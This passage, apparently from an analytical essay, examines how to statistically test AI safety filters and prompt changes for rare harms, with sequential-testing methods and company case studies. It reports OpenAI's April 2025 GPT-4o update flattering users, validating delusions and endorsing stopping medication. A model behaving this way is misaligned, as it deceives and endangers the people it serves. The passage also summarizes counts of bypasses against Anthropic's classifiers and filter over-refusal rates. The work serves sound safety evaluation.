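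Anthropic wrote that the length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which suggests an interaction but doesn't establish one. Testing all four combinations, with and without the length limit and with and without the other changes, would have shown whether the limit was harmful on its own. Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. During a gradual rollout, users who don't have the change yet can serve as a control group, as long as the analyst compares them with users who have it in the same stage.

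## Can a live test detect rare harms without causing them?

A gradual rollout can reveal only problems that occur often enough among the users who already have the change. Wrongful refusals usually do, but harmful answers may be thousands of times rarer, and a live test detects them by letting some happen.

### How many requests each error rate needs

Before comparing two versions, an operator has to decide how small a difference the test should be able to detect. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% significance level. A test that meets it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

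n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The last column below assumes a service with a million requests a day, split equally between the two versions.

| Change to detect | Requests per group | Length of test |
|---|---|---|
| Benign refusals rise from 4.0% to 4.4% | 39,000 | 2 hours |
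| Harmful answers rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 requests | 2.4 million | 5 days |
| Harmful answers rise from 1 to 1.1 per 100,000 requests | 165 million | 11 months |

The first and third rows both describe a rise of a tenth, and the third needs about 4,000 times as much data.

A live test detects a rise in harmful answers by counting the harmful answers each version gives. In the five-day test, the old version would give about 24 and the new one about 47. Putting fewer users on the new version slows the test but prevents few of those answers. With 1% of traffic, the new version would need about 1.6 million requests, which would take five months and produce about 32 harmful answers.

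These figures assume that the operator recognizes every harmful answer and never mislabels a harmless one. If reviewers find only half of the harmful answers, the test needs twice as many requests. Mislabeling harmless answers can increase the number even more. If an automated grader marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, the measured rates become 11 and 12 per 100,000, and each group needs 18 million requests. Such errors are common in practice. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari had someone read 40 answers that their software had counted as answers to harmful prompts, six were safe.

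### Why tests favor looser safeguards

Suppose a team loosens a filter, which cuts benign refusals from 4.4% to 4.0% and doubles harmful answers from 1 to 2 per 100,000 requests. The team runs a test with 39,000 requests per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the drop in refusals. During the test, the new version gives 0.8 harmful answers on average, and there is a 45% chance that it gives none. The test has less than a one in a thousand chance of showing a significant increase in harm.

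A test of a stricter filter has the opposite problem, since it easily detects the added wrongful refusals but not the reduction in harmful answers. A team that follows statistically significant results will therefore tend to launch the looser filter and reject the stricter one. On a service with a million requests a day, the looser filter prevents about 4,000 wrongful refusals a day and adds 10 harmful answers. That might be a good trade if the answers are mildly offensive and a terrible one if they help someone build a weapon, but the team has measured only the drop in refusals.

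Finding no significant increase in harm is also much weaker than showing that harm stays below a limit. If a test of n requests produces no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 39,000 requests, that is about 7.7 per 100,000, well above the doubled rate.

An operator who wants a safety limit has to state it in advance and launch only if the upper end of the confidence interval falls below it. Suppose the limit is 20 harmful answers per million requests and the new version handles a million requests. It passes if it gives 12 harmful answers or fewer, because a count of 12 is consistent with a true average of up to 19.4 per million. A version with a true rate of 10 per million will pass 79% of the time, and one exactly at the limit will pass 4% of the time.

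Under this rule, too little data prevents a launch, whereas in an ordinary test a small sample makes a launch more likely because harm is harder to detect. A version tested on only 100,000 requests can't meet the limit, since even zero harmful answers leaves a possible rate of 3 per 100,000. A version may still meet a fixed limit only because attackers happened to be quiet that week, so the operator also needs a control group from the same period.

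### OpenAI's April 2025 update

More data would not have helped in the best-known failure of this kind, because nobody was measuring the harm. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

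OpenAI changed the model's training, not a prompt or filter around it. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several candidate improvements involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. It included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

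Offline evaluations of OpenAI's new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Staff had discussed the risk, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

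The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, describes a clearer warning. In that account, users returned more often to a version known internally as HH, but the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Management reportedly released it anyway to improve engagement.

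A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because the company measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering model can do well on all three.

The problem became obvious soon after release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists users' reports that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and told someone they were a divine messenger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

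OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The changes may have interacted, or each may have made the model slightly more sycophantic and the effects simply added up. In the second case, the separate tests would have missed the effects because they didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't include figures for the individual changes that would settle this. A factorial experiment could have distinguished the two explanations, but only if it had included a measure of sycophancy.

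OpenAI promised to add such a measure to its release process and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers try a model before release.

### Checking results before the test ends

Operators won't run a live test of a safeguard for five days without checking the results. But if they check repeatedly and stop as soon as a difference is significant, they will get far more false alarms than the 5% significance level suggests.

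Early results vary widely by chance, so each additional check raises the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real effect. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial of a treatment with no effect. When each group had 143 patients, 45 had recovered in one group and 29 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). Stopping the trial then would have meant reporting an effect that didn't exist. By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

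*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how fast the false alarms accumulate. The last column gives the stricter significance level that, when used at every check, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm, using 5% each time | Level that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
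| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 100 checks, the chance of a false alarm reaches 37%, and with unlimited checks it reaches 100%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that continuous checking can more than double the false-alarm rate in a test with 10,000 observations, a common size for online tests.

A group-sequential test uses these stricter levels. The experimenter fixes the number of checks in advance and can stop at any of them. Pocock's version applies the same level every time. The O'Brien-Fleming version is very strict at first and relaxes to nearly 5% at the end, so it needs hardly any extra data. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a plan for a trial of when to start dialysis, uses levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three checks. Adding the two early checks raised the required number of patients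 from 546 to 560.

*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* finds a similarly small increase in sample size for yes-or-no outcomes. One early check raised the maximum sample from 500 per group to between 502 and 519.

Online teams often want to check a test's results whenever they like, without fixing the number of checks in advance. Johari and colleagues developed p-values and confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. For each plausible size of effect, their method calculates how many times more probable the data are with that effect than with none, then averages these ratios. The average starts at 1, and if there is no effect, it behaves like the money of a gambler who makes a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If there is no effect, an experimenter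 who stops when the average reaches 20 will therefore raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The confidence interval contains every effect size that the same procedure has not yet ruled out.

The method works in simulations and in commercial use. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulated surveys in which the results were checked after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests produced far too many false alarms, while the always-valid tests kept the false-alarm rate below 5%. A large commercial testing platform adopted Johari and colleagues' method in 2015. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related system at Adobe.

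An always-valid interval lets testers check results at any time, but even at the sample size it is tuned for, it is typically about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's precision therefore takes about 2.4 times as much data. Johari and colleagues argue that the average test can still be shorter because large effects end it early, but a rare harm seldom produces an effect large enough to do that.

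### Stopping for harm and stopping for benefit

Medical researchers designed most of these limits to prevent premature claims that a treatment works, and the limits are too slow for detecting harm. Halting a test over a false alarm delays a launch, but continuing through a real one exposes more people to harmful answers. It therefore makes sense to halt for harm on weaker evidence. The O'Brien-Fleming levels instead require the strongest evidence at the start of a test.

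The running ratio can be adapted to harm by lowering the bar. Suppose the old version gives 1 harmful answer per 100,000 requests and the operator wants to know quickly if the new one gives 2. After r requests and k harmful answers, the ratio is

2ᵏ × e^(−r/100,000).

Each harmful answer doubles it, and each 100,000 requests divides it by about 2.7. The table compares two rules for halting.

| Halt when the ratio reaches | Maximum chance of a false alarm | Average requests before halting, if harm has doubled | Harmful answers by then |
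|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 840,000 | 17 |
| 5 | 20% | 480,000 | 10 |

Four harmful answers in the first 100,000 requests are enough to halt the test under the lower bar, compared with six under the higher one. The lower bar causes up to four times as many false alarms, but it results in about seven fewer harmful answers when the harm is real. For the worst harms, a single confirmed case should halt the test until someone has examined it.

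A benefit, by contrast, should not end the test early. The fall in refusals may be clear after two hours, when the new version has probably given at most one harmful answer. If the operator launches it then, all users get a filter whose risks nobody has measured. The test should continue until it has enough data to apply the limit on harm.

Ciolino and colleagues advise treating statistical limits as guides that an independent board weighs along with everything else known about a trial. A board for AI safeguards could weigh an expert's unease alongside the A/B results. OpenAI weighed both in April 2025, but the people who wanted to launch made the decision. Halting a test should be automatic, but it is reasonable to wait for a board before resuming one.

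### Testing without exposing the public

Much of the evidence about harm can come from tests that give no user a worse answer, such as running each version on a stored collection of attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the current system answers 10% of those, which gives the 1 harmful answer per 100,000 requests in the earlier example. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 harmful requests per version. Collecting that many from live traffic would take about two million requests per version, while a test on stored attacks could finish in minutes.

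| Method | What users receive | Interactions it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test of the whole system | Current version | Among prompt, model and filters, on known attacks | New attacks and users' reactions |
| Replay of stored scores | Current version | Among thresholds, including filters that miss the same requests | Changes to prompts, models or the filters themselves |
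| Shadow run | Current version | Among filters, on live requests | Whatever users do after a different decision |
| Gradual release | New version, for a few | All kinds, if they are frequent enough | Rare harms, and attacks that start only after full release |

Offline tests are good enough for tuning some safeguards together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes how researchers tested combinations of thresholds for an input filter and an output filter. They chose the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits on three kinds of stored prompts. For ordinary multi-turn conversations, for example, the filters could raise the false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point.

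Replaying stored scores takes even less compute, but a live service's logs contain no answers to the requests its input filter blocked, so the output filter has nothing to score for them. An operator can therefore use the logs to work out what a stricter input threshold would have done, but not a looser one, which would let some of those requests through. Cognetti and Krishnamachari avoided this problem by generating an answer to every prompt in advance, and an operator could do the same in private for blocked requests.

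A shadow run shows how a new filter would treat live requests while the old one still makes the decisions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a two-stage filter this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The first stage passed 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. These figures measure how the stages work together on real traffic, which neither stage's own error rate would reveal. A new safety prompt is harder to shadow because it changes what the model writes, so the operator has to generate a second answer to each request and discard it.

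In all these methods, the user's next message is a response to the old system. If a stricter input filter blocks a request, the user may reword it in a way that also gets past the output filter, so tightening the first filter could make the second less effective. Other users may give up, start a new conversation or split the task into harmless-looking parts. Interactions between safeguards that depend on these reactions appear only when people use the new version.

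Gradual release is the first method that includes those reactions, and it limits how many people a mistake can affect. It is much less useful for detecting rare harms, since detecting a doubling in harmful answers takes five months when the new version gets 1% of traffic. An early stage without incidents mainly rules out large and frequent problems.

Automatic rollback restores the old version when a measure crosses a limit the operator has set. It can't take back information an attacker has already received. It should restore the whole configuration, not just revert the latest change. If a colleague has loosened another filter in the meantime, reverting one setting creates a combination nobody has tested.

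### What companies have reported about their filters

Anthropic has published the most figures on how often its filters intervene, and they show how much a filter's refusal rate can change between development and release. The first system in *Constitutional Classifiers* would have refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai. The researchers had deliberately made it strict for a test in which outsiders tried to break it. An improved version covering the same subjects refused 1.74%, and one that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

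Cunningham and colleagues compare their newer design's 0.05% refusal rate with that 0.38%, which makes the progress look larger than it probably was. In their table, the older design refuses only 0.073% of production traffic, so the newer design reduces refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but did worse when people attacked them.

The attack results are uncertain, like any count of rare events. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier design. If the final system had been no better than the earlier one, they would still have found one weakness or none about half the time. They also found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions from the final system. However, they had found none for the earlier design in the same program either,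 and outside experts later found methods that worked on that design.

Fable 5's filters were much stricter at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered the model's measured accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Anthropic defended blocking almost all biology at first by saying the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Starting strict also meant the company could learn quickly from wrongful refusals, which are plentiful, and loosen the filter where they clustered, without waiting for harmful answers to accumulate.

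The later reductions are hard to interpret because the descriptions vary. The 85% drop in biology-related reroutings originally covered requests of every kind, but when Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, it applied the figure to benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Further down, the announcement describes the 60% drop in cybersecurity false positives as 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session, which would include justified interventions. Anthropic also says it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities, and that the model's filters still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

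None of these reports gives a harmful-answer rate for live traffic. The refusal figures are percentages of real use, but the evidence on harm comes from people paid to attack the system or from a single reported bypass. Amazon's researchers, not a live test, prompted the tightening of Fable 5's cyber filter, and Anthropic has since opened a program for outside researchers to report more bypasses. For harms this rare, searching deliberately is far more efficient than comparing two groups of users.

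### Giving some users weaker protection

A live test of a looser safeguard randomly gives some people less protection than others. Defenders of such tests can point out that nobody knows whether the current setting is right, and that companies otherwise loosen filters for everyone at once. A test on a small group exposes fewer people than a launch and can end sooner. Strict filters also block useful help, for example when a patient wants to understand a lab result.

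Medicine accepts some experiments of this kind. *To continue or not to continue?* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assign people who have had a first episode of psychosis either to stay on medication or to reduce and stop it. An independent statistician checks after one and three years whether either group is doing much worse.

The comparison fails in two ways. Patients in a trial agree to take part and bear most of the risk themselves, but a person whose bank account is emptied with the help of a loosened filter never agreed to take part, and the user can't consent on the victim's behalf. Doctors also run such trials because they don't know which treatment is better, whereas an operator who loosens a filter usually expects more harmful answers and wants to find out how many.

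Secrecy makes the objection stronger. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that made the model less effective on requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison recounts that Anthropic apologized after an outcry and made the intervention visible. That wasn't a randomized test, but users might reasonably feel the same way about being secretly included in one. But telling users that they are in the group with weaker safeguards would also tell attackers which accounts to use. A company can at least disclose that it runs such tests and what it will never vary in them.

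Some companies choose who gets looser safeguards instead of assigning them at random. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a pilot that gives people who defend computer systems access to its most capable models, and Anthropic has similar programs for security and the life sciences. This gives looser safeguards to those who need them most. But vetted professionals are much less likely than the public to misuse a model, so a low rate of harm among them is poor evidence that the same settings would be safe for everyone. Volunteers in an alpha phase also differ from other users.

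An operator can also test in the other direction, by giving a random group stricter safeguards and leaving everyone else's unchanged. This reduces nobody's protection, and it shows how many legitimate requests the extra strictness would block. It can't show that loosening the safeguards is safe, because requests just below the current threshold may be quite different from those just above it.

The severity of the harm should probably decide whether a live test is acceptable. A randomized test of a slightly looser filter for crude language is easy to defend if it has a limit and an automatic halt. The same test is harder to defend for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, because it could detect a doubling in harmful answers only after the model had given dozens of them.
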